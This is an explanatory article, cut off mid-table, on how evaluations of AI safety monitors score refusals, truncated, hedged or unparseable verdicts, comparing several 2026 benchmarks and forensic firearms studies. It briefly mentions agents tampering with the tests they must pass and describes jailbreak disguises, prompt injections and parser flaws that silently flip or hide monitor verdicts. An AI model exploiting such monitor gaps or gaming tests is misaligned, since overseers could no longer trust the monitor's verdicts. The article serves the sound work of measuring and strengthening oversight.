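# How to score AI safety monitors that refuse, hedge or give no readable verdict

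## What a monitor's verdict is and how it can be missing

An AI safety monitor is a program that reads a prompt, a model's output or an AI agent's actions and decides whether anything in them is harmful. Companies run monitors alongside their language models to catch, for instance, a user asking for weapons instructions or an agent tampering with the tests it has to pass. To test a monitor, researchers run it on cases whose right answers they already know and count how often it gets them right. But a monitor may decline the task, stop mid-sentence or write something the scoring program cannot read. Evaluators can leave such cases out, count them as errors, count them as alarms, or let the monitor abstain for a stated penalty. Their choice, called the scoring rule, can change a monitor's results by many percentage points. Forensic scientists and medical researchers have argued over the same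 problem with their own inconclusive results.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitors of two broad types from 17 developers. Some are specialized guardrails, models that their developers trained for safety classification, such as Meta's Llama Guard. The rest are general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the evaluators instruct to classify. A small classifier that computes a score for each of two labels cannot refuse, but a general-purpose model answers in free text and can write something other than a verdict. In the benchmark's tests on disguised requests and hidden instructions, all five specialized detectors gave a verdict on every prompt, while 13 of the 14 general-purpose models failed to do so on at least one.

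Other monitors check what a model does with a task. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the monitor a task and a model's solution, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and ask whether the solution contains misbehaviour, such as code with a security hole the user did not ask for.

### One case from prompt to score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to watch a neighbour's home camera without the neighbour noticing, and the evaluators have labelled this request harmful. The harness, the code that runs the evaluation, pastes the request into an instruction and sends the combined text to the monitor. Waibl and colleagues gave every general-purpose model the same short instruction, centred on the line "Output 1 if harmful, 0 if benign". In the simpler of their two prompts, Yang and colleagues asked for a JSON object with a single true-or-false field. The monitor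 returns a string of text, the raw reply. In the first format, the correct reply to this request is "1".

A parser then turns the string into a label. The parser in *BELLS-O* checks whether the reply begins with 0, 1, "safe" or "unsafe". Here the label is "flag". The harness compares it with the known answer and records the case as a detection. If the monitor had replied "0", the label would have been "pass" and the harness would have recorded a miss.

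Parsers differ widely in which replies they accept. Much of the detailed documentation comes from research on "judges", language models that grade other models' work on many kinds of tasks, and safety monitors use the same machinery. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that review formalized mathematics, is strict. For its plain prompt, it accepts a reply only if the entire text is the word "aligned" or "misaligned", ignoring capitalization and surrounding whitespace. *SLMJury* (2026) tries six patterns in turn, starting with a verdict in a formatted box, then one in bold type, and ending with the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the reply. It records the verdict as undefined only if all six fail. *SLMJury* would therefore find a verdict in a rambling answer that ends in "so this is incorrect", while a parser as strict as the one in *LeanReviewBench* would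 reject it.

The parser can also be a language model. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads each judge's free-form evaluation and extracts the verdicts. Its instructions require it to return exactly as many true-or-false verdicts as there were questions, so it has no proper way to report a missing one.

### How the verdict goes missing

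A verdict is missing when the monitor's response contains no readable flag-or-pass decision. The invented replies below all answer the camera request.

| What comes back | Kind | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| An empty reply and a status code for a blocked request | Provider block | The provider's safety filter |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with spying on someone." | Written refusal | The monitor |
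| "The user wants to view a camera without the owner's knowledge. Whether this" | Truncation | The monitor, the harness or both |
| "Harmful, I'd say." (the parser accepts only 0 or 1) | Unparseable output | The monitor, the harness or both |
| No reply and a timeout message | Technical error | The harness or the network |
| "50" (on a scale from 0 to 100) | Hedged verdict | The monitor |
| "UNSURE" (the instruction offers this word) | Abstention | The monitor, with permission |

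Unlike the other cases, a provider block need not come from the monitoring model. Companies that sell access to language models run their own safety filters, and a harmful prompt sent for classification can trigger them. Anthropic's interface then returns an empty reply with the stop reason "refusal", and xAI's returns the message "Content violates usage guidelines". Waibl and colleagues count a block as a verdict of "harmful", reasoning that the provider has reported a judgement about the content. They don't count a written refusal this way, because the model has reacted to the user's question instead of classifying it. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, also record declines flagged by the provider separately from unparseable output. They note that the two look alike once parsing has failed but are different facts about a judge.

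The word "refuse" can mean a verdict or the absence of one. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a system that screens plans for editing genomes and returns "allow", "flag-for-review" or "refuse", which is the strictest of its three verdicts. When the same researchers tried language models as judges of biological sequences, a refusal meant there was no scored answer, and they counted refusals separately from missing calls, technical failures and scored answers. A parser that only searched replies for the word "refuse" would confuse the two meanings.

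A reply is truncated when it reaches the harness's cap on length, which is counted in tokens (word fragments). *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a judge whose verdict came at the end of its reply. The verdict was lost whenever the reply, including any internal reasoning, ran past 4,096 tokens, and only about 76% of calls could be parsed. After the researchers switched to structured output, where the interface forces the reply into a fixed schema, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge. They attributed the earlier losses to the measurement, "not a model-quality finding". Waibl and colleagues instead blame the model for their truncated replies, because their cap was small but ample for the one-word label the model was told to give. Both explanations seem right for their own set-ups. A model that writes an essay when the prompt asks for a single digit is at fault, but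 a cap that cuts off a long answer before its conclusion is a mistake in the harness. A higher cap will not always help, because some replies repeat endlessly. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) lists such repetition among the causes of truncated judge replies, alongside malformed JSON and refusals that break the required format.

Whether a reply is unparseable depends on the parser as well as the reply. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 37 conversational models as judges and kept the 30 that produced valid JSON in at least 90% of their replies. One state-of-the-art model tended to leave off closing brackets or put stray spaces into its verdicts, so the researchers made the parser more forgiving to avoid excluding it so early. That was probably sensible, but a more forgiving parser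 can lower a model's failure count without any change in the model.

A reply can also have the right format and still contain no decision. In the study of non-English developer support, some judges returned valid JSON with nothing informative inside. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges that compare two responses, rejects replies that give conflicting decisions or copy the template "A/B/Tie" without choosing. It therefore reports both the share of outputs that follow the format strictly and the share of expected verdicts that the parser could recover regardless of format.

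Technical errors, such as a network failure or a rate limit, carry no information about the monitor's judgement, but they are easy to mishandle. The obvious remedy is to send the case again. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the software's built-in retries for such errors. If a call still fails, or if the reply can't be recovered, the case is labelled "unknown" and scored 0.0, the same score as a failed safety test. The final figures therefore don't distinguish a dropped connection from a garbled answer.

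Abstention differs from everything above because the monitor has done what the instruction allows. The judge in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gathers evidence before it decides whether harm occurred. It can stop early because it reaches a step limit, crashes, or repeats the same read-only query five times. It can also finish normally and return "Unverifiable" because it never observed the evidence that its own criteria require. An early stop is a breakdown, whereas "Unverifiable" may well be the correct answer, and an evaluation that pools the two can't distinguish them. A hedged verdict, such as the score of 50 or a middle label like "controversial", is also readable, but the evaluators have to decide whether it counts as a flag or a pass.

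### Faults that leave no gap

Separating the monitor's behaviour from harness faults is useful in practice because evaluators can repair the harness and run the cases again, or often just parse the stored replies again. A written refusal, however, is part of what a buyer of that monitor would get. Some harness faults never show up as missing verdicts because they produce a wrong label instead.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parsing bug that recorded "incorrect" verdicts as "correct". A judge marked a small model's answers to trivia questions, and the first run showed 190 answers correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. The researchers had read transcripts with plainly wrong answers, so they looked for the cause. Their parser searched each of the judge's replies for "CORRECT" first, and that string also appears in "INCORRECT". Any safety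 harness that searches for "safe" before "unsafe" will likewise record every "unsafe" verdict as "safe".

In *Unread or Unenforced* (2026), the harness read one guardrail's verdict from the wrong position. It compared the model's internal scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" where the verdict should be, rather than reading the text. The guardrail put two line breaks before its verdict, so reading the first position gave a block rate of zero for a guardrail that blocks almost everything. Comparing scores returns a verdict even when there is none to read, because one of the two is nearly always higher. The paper's safeguard is to report how much of the model's probability falls on the two labels at that position, and to treat a value well short of one as a format failure. A low count of missing verdicts is reassuring only if someone has also checked that the recorded verdicts match what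 the monitor wrote.

### The table and the four rules

Once every reply is classified as a flag, a pass or a missing verdict, six counts describe the whole result. Medical researchers use the same layout for diagnostic tests that can come back inconclusive.

| | Harmful cases | Benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a | d |
| Missing | b | e |
| Passed | c | f |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the remaining harmful cases are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Coverage is the share of all cases on which it gives a verdict, (a + c + d + f) divided by the total, and can also be calculated for each column separately.

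If the middle row is empty, the first two measures are straightforward. Yang and colleagues define their miss rate as the misbehaviour that the monitor classified as benign, divided by that number plus the misbehaviour it detected. In the table's notation this is c / (a + c), which, as written, excludes missing verdicts (b). But code that reads an absent field as "false" would move all of b into c, and readers couldn't tell this from the formula.

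Four rules for the middle row follow, with an invented monitor as an example. The monitor flagged 700 of 1,000 harmful cases and passed 100, with 200 verdicts missing. It flagged 20 of 1,000 benign cases and passed 900, with 80 verdicts missing.

| Rule for a missing verdict | Detection rate | Example | False-positive rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | a / (a + c) | 87.5% | d / (d + f) | 2.2% |
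| Count as error | a / (a + b + c) | 70% | (d + e) / (d + e + f) | 10% |
| Count as alarm | (a + b) / (a + b + c) | 90% | (d + e) / (d + e + f) | 10% |
| Count as pass | a / (a + b + c) | 70% | d / (d + e + f) | 2% |

So the same 2,000 replies support a detection rate anywhere from 70% to 90%, and a false-positive rate of 2% or of 10%.

"Error" and "pass" give the same detection rate, because both count a missing verdict on a harmful case as a miss. They give different false-positive rates, because "error" counts the 80 missing verdicts on benign cases as false positives and "pass" does not. On this monitor, the false-positive rate is five times as high under "error". If a paper states only that "we count a missing verdict as wrong", it could mean either method, so readers need to know how missing verdicts are scored on both harmful and benign cases.

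A deployed system also could not follow the "error" rule. When it receives no verdict, it must either let the case through (fail-open, the "pass" rule) or hold it back (fail-closed, the "alarm" rule) without knowing whether the case is harmful. The "error" rule uses the true label to pick the worse outcome each time. It is therefore a penalty, which may be reasonable in a benchmark but does not predict how the system will behave.

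"Pass" gives the lowest rate the missing verdicts could have produced, and "alarm" gives the highest. The gap between them equals the share of verdicts missing in that column, which here is 20 points for detection and 8 for false positives. The "exclude" rate always falls between them. It is the rate we would get if the missing cases had split in the same proportion as the answered ones, so that the monitor would have flagged 175 of the 200 missing harmful cases and passed 25. The "exclude" detection rate of 87.5% also equals the "pass" rate of 70% divided by the 80% coverage on harmful cases.

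A reader who has the "exclude" rates and the coverage of each column can therefore work out all the other rates. Overall coverage is not enough, because this monitor's 280 missing verdicts would give the same 86% coverage whether they were all on harmful cases or all on benign ones.

Some evaluations apply more than one rule. *LeanReviewBench* leaves failures out when it computes precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the detection rate), but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy (the share of all cases that the model gets right). Under these rules, the invented monitor would have a recall of 87.5% and an accuracy of 80%. Its accuracy on the cases it answered is 93%. All three figures are correct, but a reader would have trouble seeing how they can describe one monitor unless each is reported with its rule.

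## What published evaluations do with missing verdicts

Some evaluators publish their rule for missing verdicts and the number of cases it covers, while others publish neither. Waibl and colleagues give the fullest account, explaining how they treat each kind of missing verdict and reporting a count for each monitor. Yang and colleagues define two formulas but don't mention replies that fit neither label. Other researchers count blocked replies as harmful or fill in missing verdicts by hand.

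### Exclusion with a published count

*BELLS-O* appeared in June 2026 and was revised in November. It is meant to help companies choose a monitor, so it measures speed and cost as well as detection and false positives. Its content-moderation tests contain 1,400 user requests, 1,100 of them harmful, and 1,300 request-response pairs, 1,000 of them harmful. The harmful requests fall into 11 categories, such as self-harm and cyberattacks. The tests leave out borderline content, so a missing verdict on them is probably not just the result of a hard case.

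A second group of tests covers jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it or by placing it among questions about cooking. A prompt injection hides an instruction in text that the model processes. Nineteen of the monitors each received 21,277 prompts in these tests.

The researchers count provider blocks as "harmful" verdicts. They exclude every other kind of missing verdict (written refusals, truncated replies, unparseable replies and provider errors) from both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and they mark each affected rate with an asterisk. They note that such a rate measures how often the monitor is right when it answers, but not how often it answers. In a run about six months earlier, they had scored written refusals as misses.

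The totals for the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, over about 404,000 prompts, are as follows.

| What came back | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Provider block | 9,017 | Counts as "harmful" |
| Written refusal | 5,228 | Excluded |
| Truncated reply | 2,795 | Excluded |
| Unparseable reply | 685 | Excluded |
| Provider error | 26 | Excluded |
| No response from the interface | 44 | Left out, without an asterisk |

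The four kinds of excluded reply total 8,734, or 2.16% of the prompts. There are more provider blocks than excluded replies, so treating blocks as verdicts affects more cases than excluding the other replies does.

The average of 2.16% also describes most monitors poorly. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on 24.9% of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none on 10.3%. These two models account for 86% of the exclusions, and the other 17 monitors gave no verdict on an average of only about 0.3% of the prompts. Most of the missing verdicts from gpt-oss-20b were written refusals, while most of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were truncated replies. Anthropic's filter blocked another 4,099 of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If those are also counted as missing, the model itself produced a readable label for only about 70% of the prompts, although its published rates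 are based on nearly 90% of them.

Missing verdicts were rarer on content moderation. Waibl and colleagues ran nearly all of these tests five times and report averages. In 32 of the 47 combinations of monitor and dataset, the monitor labelled every prompt. The main exception was again gpt-oss-20b, which gave no verdict on 19.7% of the user requests, or about 276 of 1,400. Of these, 224 were written refusals, 46 were truncated replies and 6 were unparseable. The next highest share was 2.1%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no other monitor reached 1%.

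Specialized guardrails occasionally failed here too. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI trained for safety classification, refused about 8 of the 1,400 requests, and Llama Guard 4 produced one truncated reply in 1,300. These failures are too rare to affect the results, but they show that training a model for classification doesn't guarantee a verdict if the model still writes its answer as text.

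Waibl and colleagues call a monitor that declines a fifth of its traffic "unusable however accurate it is on the rest". That seems right for most deployments. But their rule removes the unanswered fifth before they calculate the detection rate for gpt-oss-20b, so the published rate doesn't reflect the problem. To see how many verdicts are missing, a reader has to notice the asterisk and look up the count.

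The saved results of the jailbreak runs do not include Anthropic's stop reason, so the researchers treated empty replies as blocks by Anthropic. Any Claude reply that was empty for another reason would therefore also count as "harmful". For these runs, the researchers separately report the number of missing verdicts on benign prompts, which readers need to apply a different rule. The corresponding table for content moderation has only totals.

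### Binary metrics with no rule for other replies

Yang and colleagues published *AutoMonitor-Bench* in January 2026. It pairs 1,505 solutions that contain misbehaviour with benign solutions to the same tasks, for a total of 3,010 cases. They tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source, and reported a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each. The formulas for both rates assume that every reply is either "misbehaviour" or "benign".

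Their two prompts push the monitor towards one of these labels. The second prompt requires categories of misbehaviour and exact quotations as evidence, as well as the true-or-false answer, and instructs the monitor to "mark no misbehavior" if the evidence is insufficient. An unsure monitor that follows this instruction returns a pass, so the score can't distinguish a monitor that found nothing from one that suspected misbehaviour but lacked sufficient evidence.

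Neither the main text nor the appendices state how often a model refused, ran out of tokens or returned broken JSON, or what the researchers did when this happened, though their evaluation code must handle a broken reply somehow. The paper does give a rule for a similar problem in building the dataset. To create cases of sycophancy (answers that follow a user's wrong suggestion), the researchers gave a model up to five rounds to produce a usable response and skipped the question if it did not.

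This makes some of the results harder to interpret. Qwen3-0.6B has the highest miss rate of the 22 monitors and a fairly low false-alarm rate. It is a very small model, and such models probably have the most trouble with a strict format. It may be bad at spotting misbehaviour, but broken JSON alone would produce the same pattern if the harness treats a missing field as "false".

Across all 22 monitors, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate have a correlation of −0.54, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Some of this correlation could come from the scoring. Counting missing verdicts as passes raises misses and lowers false alarms, and counting them as alarms does the reverse. Under either rule, differences in how often monitors fail to answer can add to a negative correlation.

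The researchers' explanation is probably mostly right, because some monitors flag more readily than others. For example, gpt-oss-120b has the lowest false-alarm rate in the benchmark and the fourth-highest miss rate. In Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, the same model gave no verdict on only 0.33% of prompts. The tasks are different, but this suggests that gpt-oss-120b really does flag less readily. There is no similar evidence for the smallest models.

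The comparison between the two prompts has the same weakness. On violations of safety rules and permissions, the prompt that asks for evidence lowered the miss rate and sharply raised the false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors over-interpret the text when they have to quote from it. That is plausible, but the evidence prompt also requires a longer and more complicated JSON object, and a harness that counted broken JSON as a flag would have the same effect on both rates. Reporting the number of unreadable replies would settle the question.

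### Blocked replies counted as harmful

In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell harmful jokes from harmless ones in English and Arabic. They used 3,000 texts, 6,005 images and 1,202 videos, and took the correct labels from a majority vote of seven annotators. When a company's interface returned an empty or blocked reply, they recorded the verdict as "harmful".

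They reason that excluding blocked cases would improve a model's score by removing difficult samples, and that every model should face the same inputs. This is a good reason to keep the blocked cases in the denominator, but not to label them "harmful", because counting them as errors would also keep the inputs equal. Waibl and colleagues reach the same rule by arguing that the provider's filter has judged the content, which does support the "harmful" label.

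Sharshar and colleagues call their rule conservative, but that depends on the metric. A model gets credit for a detection when a filter blocks a harmful joke, which is generous, and a false positive when the filter blocks a harmless one. The researchers emphasize the share of harmful jokes that a model catches, which the rule can raise but never lower.

Missing verdicts are too rare here to matter much. The reported counts for five proprietary models add up to 82 empty or blocked replies in about 40,800 classifications, or 0.2%. The highest share was 0.5%, for Gemini 3 Pro on videos. The main text mentions only Google's Gemini models, but the appendix lists 18 such replies for GPT-5.2, about as many as for Gemini 2.5 Pro (17).

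The researchers conclude that these cases do not materially affect the aggregate results. This must be true of overall accuracy, which can't change by more than half a point. It is less certain for each class, because only 165 of the 1,202 videos are harmless. If all six of the videos on which Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing were harmless, the rule would add 3.6 points to its false-positive rate on videos. The real effect is likely smaller, since filters presumably stop harmful videos more often than harmless ones, but the published counts don't separate the two classes.

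The counts also leave out open-source models. Sharshar and colleagues observed that some open-source image models produced replies resembling refusals, or labelled almost everything "safe" by default. Readers cannot use the published counts to distinguish these models' wrong verdicts from missing ones.

### When the judge returns no label

In the evaluations above, the model that gives no verdict is the one under test. Many other safety evaluations test a chatbot and use a judge to label its replies. In those evaluations, a missing verdict is a gap in the measurement, not evidence that the chatbot did anything wrong.

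Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, sent 100 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, once in English and once in Somali, to see whether the models refuse equally often in both languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each of the 800 replies as "refused", "complied" or "unclear". For 34 of them (4.25%), Anthropic's interface returned the stop reason "refusal" instead of a label. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labelled these 34 by hand and marked them in the data as human-labelled.

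| Hand label | English replies | Somali replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Complied | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Unclear | 0 | 17 | 17 |

The most accurate single default label would have been "unclear", which is right for half of the cases. Counting blocked judgements as harmful replies would have been wrong for 31 of the 34. It would also have increased the number of replies labelled "complied" by about 60%, from 51 to 82, even though the judge failed on less than 5% of the replies.

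Waibl and colleagues tested the same model and count this stop reason as a verdict of "harmful". The two decisions are compatible because the researchers are measuring different things. Waibl and colleagues want to know whether a piece of content is harmful, and a block by a safety filter is some evidence that it is. Dahir wants to know whether a model went along with a harmful request. The judge has to read that request in every case, so the filter can react to it even when the model's reply is a polite refusal. The 14 hand labels of "refused" show that this often happened.

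Only one person hand-labelled the 34 blocked replies that the judge couldn't label, with no second annotator. Dahir also checked the judge on a random sample of 80 replies, but six of these were blocked and had no judge label to compare. Agreement was perfect on the other 74, which gives no evidence about the blocked replies. The risk is small because it affects only 34 of 800 replies, and Dahir reports it openly.

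A judge can also return a label for replies that contain no answer. In Somali, 273 of the 400 replies were "unclear", usually because the model wrote incoherent text, changed the subject or used the wrong language. Dahir's headline figures count these as non-refusals. On that count, Gemma-2-9B refused 60% of the Somali requests and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 25%, so Gemma looks much safer. With the unclear replies excluded, both refused about 86%. Dahir gives both sets of figures and warns against interpreting the low refusal rates as willingness to help with harm.

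*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a study of models that give up correct answers under pressure, separately reports a category similar to missing verdicts: conversations in which the model withdrew its answer after a user objected but did not commit to another one. This happened in 1.4% of conversations with a Qwen model and 8.2% of those with a Llama model. The two models switched to wrong answers at similar rates, 41.8% for Qwen and 43.1% for Llama. Counting the withdrawn answers as wrong would raise these rates to 43.2% and 51.4%, and most of the gap between the models would come from the withdrawn answers.

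### Recovering a verdict before scoring

Evaluators can also try to obtain the missing verdict, most simply by asking again, which leaves fewer cases for the scoring rule to decide. In *AutoSec-RAN*, Mishra, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer security questions about mobile networks and had a judge score each answer between 0 and 1 on several criteria. If their parser rejects the judge's output, they retry up to three times with little randomness in the judge's sampling. If that fails too, they exclude the item. They do not assign a default score or correct anything by hand.

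The number of exclusions could matter a great deal in such a case. Mishra and colleagues set a threshold of 0.70, and their model's mean score was 0.713. They give this mean for all 313 items, so the retries seem to have recovered nearly every score. If the judge had failed on six items and the other 307 had the same mean, scoring those six as zero would have lowered the overall mean to 0.699, just below the threshold.

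Two more judges from a different model family scored the same answers. The researchers used them to check whether the judges rank the answers consistently, not to fill in missing verdicts. A second judge could do both, but it may be more lenient or stricter than the first, in which case the scores it fills in would mean something slightly different from the rest.

Asking again can produce a verdict even if the evaluators change nothing. Waibl and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b five times on the same 1,400 requests with its randomness set to zero. The number of requests without a verdict still ranged from 260 to 299, so at least 39 requests that got no verdict in the worst run got one in the best run.

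When the monitor itself is being tested, however, the score describes the monitor together with its retries, which take more time and cost more money. That is fine if the company using the monitor will also retry. If it won't, the evaluation overstates how often the monitor will give a verdict. Labeling the missing cases by hand is worse. This is reasonable for a judge, which is used to measure something else, but for a monitor under test it would replace the monitor's answers with the correct ones.

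Sometimes the harness loses or distorts a verdict that is in the reply. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a parsing bug turned every "INCORRECT" into "CORRECT". The researchers changed the parser to match whole words and look for "INCORRECT" first. They had saved the transcripts, so they did not have to run the tested models again. Marking one model's answers took roughly 1,000 judge calls and a few minutes, whereas generating them had taken hours. Before trusting any label, they recommend checking the distribution of verdicts for impossible values, such as a count of zero for an outcome that is known to occur.

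This check takes little effort, and every evaluation of monitors could include it. But it only catches errors large enough to look absurd. A parser that misreads one verdict in twenty would still produce a believable distribution. Finding smaller errors probably requires reading some of the replies. The researchers also read all 11 of the judge's "retracted" and "unclear" verdicts in their pilot, and found one reply that the judge had called unclear although the model had repeated its answer in unusual words.

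### The practices compared

| Evaluation | Date | What was missing | Rule | Count disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | January 2026 | Not stated | None stated | No |
| Waibl and colleagues | June 2026, revised November 2026 | Provider blocks, refusals, truncated and unparseable replies, errors | Blocks count as harmful; the rest are excluded and marked | Yes, by monitor and cause |
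| Sharshar and colleagues | 2026 | Empty or blocked replies | Count as harmful | Yes, for proprietary models |
| Dahir | 2026 | 34 labels from the judge; 4 failed calls | Hand labels; retries for the failed calls | Yes, by language and label |
| Mishra and colleagues | 2026 | Malformed scores from the judge | Up to three retries, then excluded | Mean given for all 313 items |
| *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* | September 2026 | Nothing visible; the parser reversed the "incorrect" verdicts | Corrected parser, all answers marked again | Yes, for the faulty run |

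The rate of missing verdicts doesn't explain which evaluators disclose it. Sharshar and colleagues published a count for a failure that affected 0.2% of their classifications, while readers of *AutoMonitor-Bench* can't tell whether the share was zero or 20%.

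## The case for leaving missing verdicts out of the score

A monitor that replies "I can't help with that" gives no verdict on whether the prompt is harmful, so evaluators have nothing to compare with the right answer. This is the main argument for excluding missing verdicts, as Waibl and colleagues do in *BELLS-O*. Forensic scientists make the same argument about examiners who compare two bullets and report "inconclusive". Biedermann (2026), in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, calls such an answer "a void". Scoring it as an error means assuming that the examiner should have said something else, which in Biedermann's view is a value judgement about the case rather than a comparison with the truth.

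A default label also adds data that the monitor never produced. If evaluators count every refusal on a benign prompt as a pass, the monitor gets credit for recognizing prompts it never classified. The default may be wrong, too. When Dahir hand-labelled 34 replies that a judge had failed to label, "complied" was the right label for only three.

Exclusion also separates how often a monitor gives a verdict from how often its verdicts are right. Suppose a monitor gives a verdict on 80% of harmful cases and flags 95% of those. If missing verdicts count as misses, its detection rate is 76%, the same as that of a monitor that answers every case and misses 24% of the harmful ones. The first monitor may only need a higher token cap or a backup for the cases it leaves unanswered, whereas the second needs to get better at recognizing harm.

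This argument works only if evaluators publish both facts. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, imagine one method that always answers "inconclusive" and another that is always right. Neither makes a false identification or a false exclusion, so both have error rates of zero, although the first is useless. They conclude that a summary of a method's performance is incomplete if readers can't reconstruct the full table of outcomes from it. Readers can't do that from an "exclude" rate alone, so it needs to be reported with the coverage of harmful and of benign cases.

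### When answered cases can stand for all cases

Most readers will assume a detection rate measures how well the monitor catches harmful content in general, not just in the cases it answered. For an "exclude" rate, that assumption is safe only if hard and easy cases are equally likely to lack a verdict.

Suppose three equally skilled monitors are tested on 1,000 harmful cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. When they give a verdict, they flag 95% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones. They differ only in which cases they leave without a verdict.

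| Monitor | Easy cases answered | Hard cases answered | Cases flagged | "Exclude" detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 800 | 200 | 840 | 84% |
| Skips a fifth of the cases at random | 640 | 160 | 672 | 84% |
| Skips every hard case | 800 | 0 | 760 | 95% |

Verdicts missing at random leave the detection rate unchanged. The monitor that skips the hard cases scores 11 points higher than the one that answers everything, while catching 80 fewer harmful cases. In general, the increase equals the share of cases missing times the difference between the detection rate on the answered cases and the rate the monitor would have had on the missing ones. Here that is 20% of 55 points, or 11 points.

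Excluding missing verdicts can also make a monitor look worse than it is. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may be most likely to refuse the most blatant ones, which it would probably have flagged if it had answered. Excluding truncated replies may instead make the monitor look better than it is, because a model that reasons at length about a difficult case is more likely to hit the token cap. The net effect could therefore differ between two monitors with the same coverage.

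Evaluators can partly check whether the cases a monitor left unanswered were unusually hard by looking at how other monitors did on them. If the others flagged those cases about as often as they flagged the remaining cases, the unanswered ones were probably not unusually hard. The check is imperfect because a case can be hard for one monitor and easy for another, but it requires no new data if several monitors have run on the same test.

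### How firearms examiners are tested

Firearms examiners have been at the centre of a long dispute about this assumption. When a gun fires, it leaves marks on the bullet and on the cartridge case, the metal shell that held the powder. An examiner might compare a cartridge case from a crime scene with cases fired from a suspect's gun. The examiner first checks features shared by all guns of the same design, such as caliber. If these match, the examiner uses a microscope to compare the marks left by the individual gun's imperfections. Enough agreement leads to an "identification" (same gun), enough disagreement to an "elimination" (different guns), and not enough of either to a finding of "inconclusive".

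Researchers measure how often firearms examiners are wrong by firing the guns themselves, so that they know which items came from the same gun, and sending the items to working examiners. These are called black-box studies because they record the examiners' decisions but not their reasoning. The results have legal consequences because US judges consider a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit it as evidence.

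Inconclusive findings were rare in early studies, in which every questioned bullet had a match among the known ones. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) cites one such study in which examiners judged only 8 of 7,605 bullets unsuitable or unmatchable. Inconclusive findings rose sharply once researchers included items with no match, as happens in real cases.

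*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports a large study of this second type, in which 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons, about half of them between cartridge cases from the same gun. The examiners reached a definite conclusion 1,429 times and were wrong six times. The other 382 findings, or 21.1%, were inconclusive.

| | Inconclusives excluded | Inconclusives in the denominator |
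|---|---|---|
| Same-gun pairs correctly identified | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| Different-gun pairs correctly eliminated | 99.1% | 63.5% |

The second row changes much more because examiners reported "inconclusive" for 35.9% of the different-gun pairs and only 6.5% of the same-gun pairs. An innocent suspect's case would involve a different-gun pair, so a definite answer on these pairs could clear someone.

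The study also shows how excluding inconclusives can hide difficulty. Guyll and colleagues used two models of pistol, a Beretta and a HiPoint, and chose the Beretta because its marks are harder to compare. With inconclusives excluded, examiners correctly identified 99.8% of same-gun pairs from Berettas and 100% from HiPoints. With inconclusives in the denominator, the rates were 87.4% and 99.3%. Most of the Beretta's added difficulty showed up as inconclusives, so excluding them removed nearly all of the difference. A safety benchmark that excludes missing verdicts could similarly hide a difference between results on plain and disguised requests.

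Still, Guyll and colleagues see a use for excluding inconclusive decisions. If two studies have very different inconclusive rates because one used harder items, comparing only the definite decisions may give a fairer picture of the examiners. They recommend reporting results both with and without the inconclusives. A similar case for monitors would be two evaluations with different token caps, where the harness causes part of the difference in coverage.

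They also found that an inconclusive finding carries information, because it was about 5.6 times as likely for a different-gun pair as for a same-gun pair. Missing verdicts from a monitor can be informative too, if they are more common on harmful cases than on benign ones. An evaluation that leaves them out of an error rate can still use this information elsewhere, but one that discards them entirely loses it.

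### Whether an inconclusive finding can be wrong

Arkes and Koehler (2021) give the best-known defence of exclusion in forensic science. As Swofford and colleagues summarize it, an examiner who reports an inconclusive finding is saying that the available evidence is insufficient. Two bullets came from either one gun or two, and "inconclusive" is not a third possibility that could turn out to be true or false. Arkes and Koehler therefore oppose scoring it as correct or incorrect when calculating error rates.

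This position is stricter than the usual practice in firearms studies, which keeps inconclusives in the denominator but never counts them as errors. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, reported an FBI study with 173 examiners. Dorfman and Valliant use its 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns to show how much the scoring rule matters. Examiners wrongly matched 20 pairs to the same gun, correctly judged that 961 came from different guns, and called 1,861 inconclusive.

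| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the denominator, not counted as errors | 20 / 2,842 | 0.70% |
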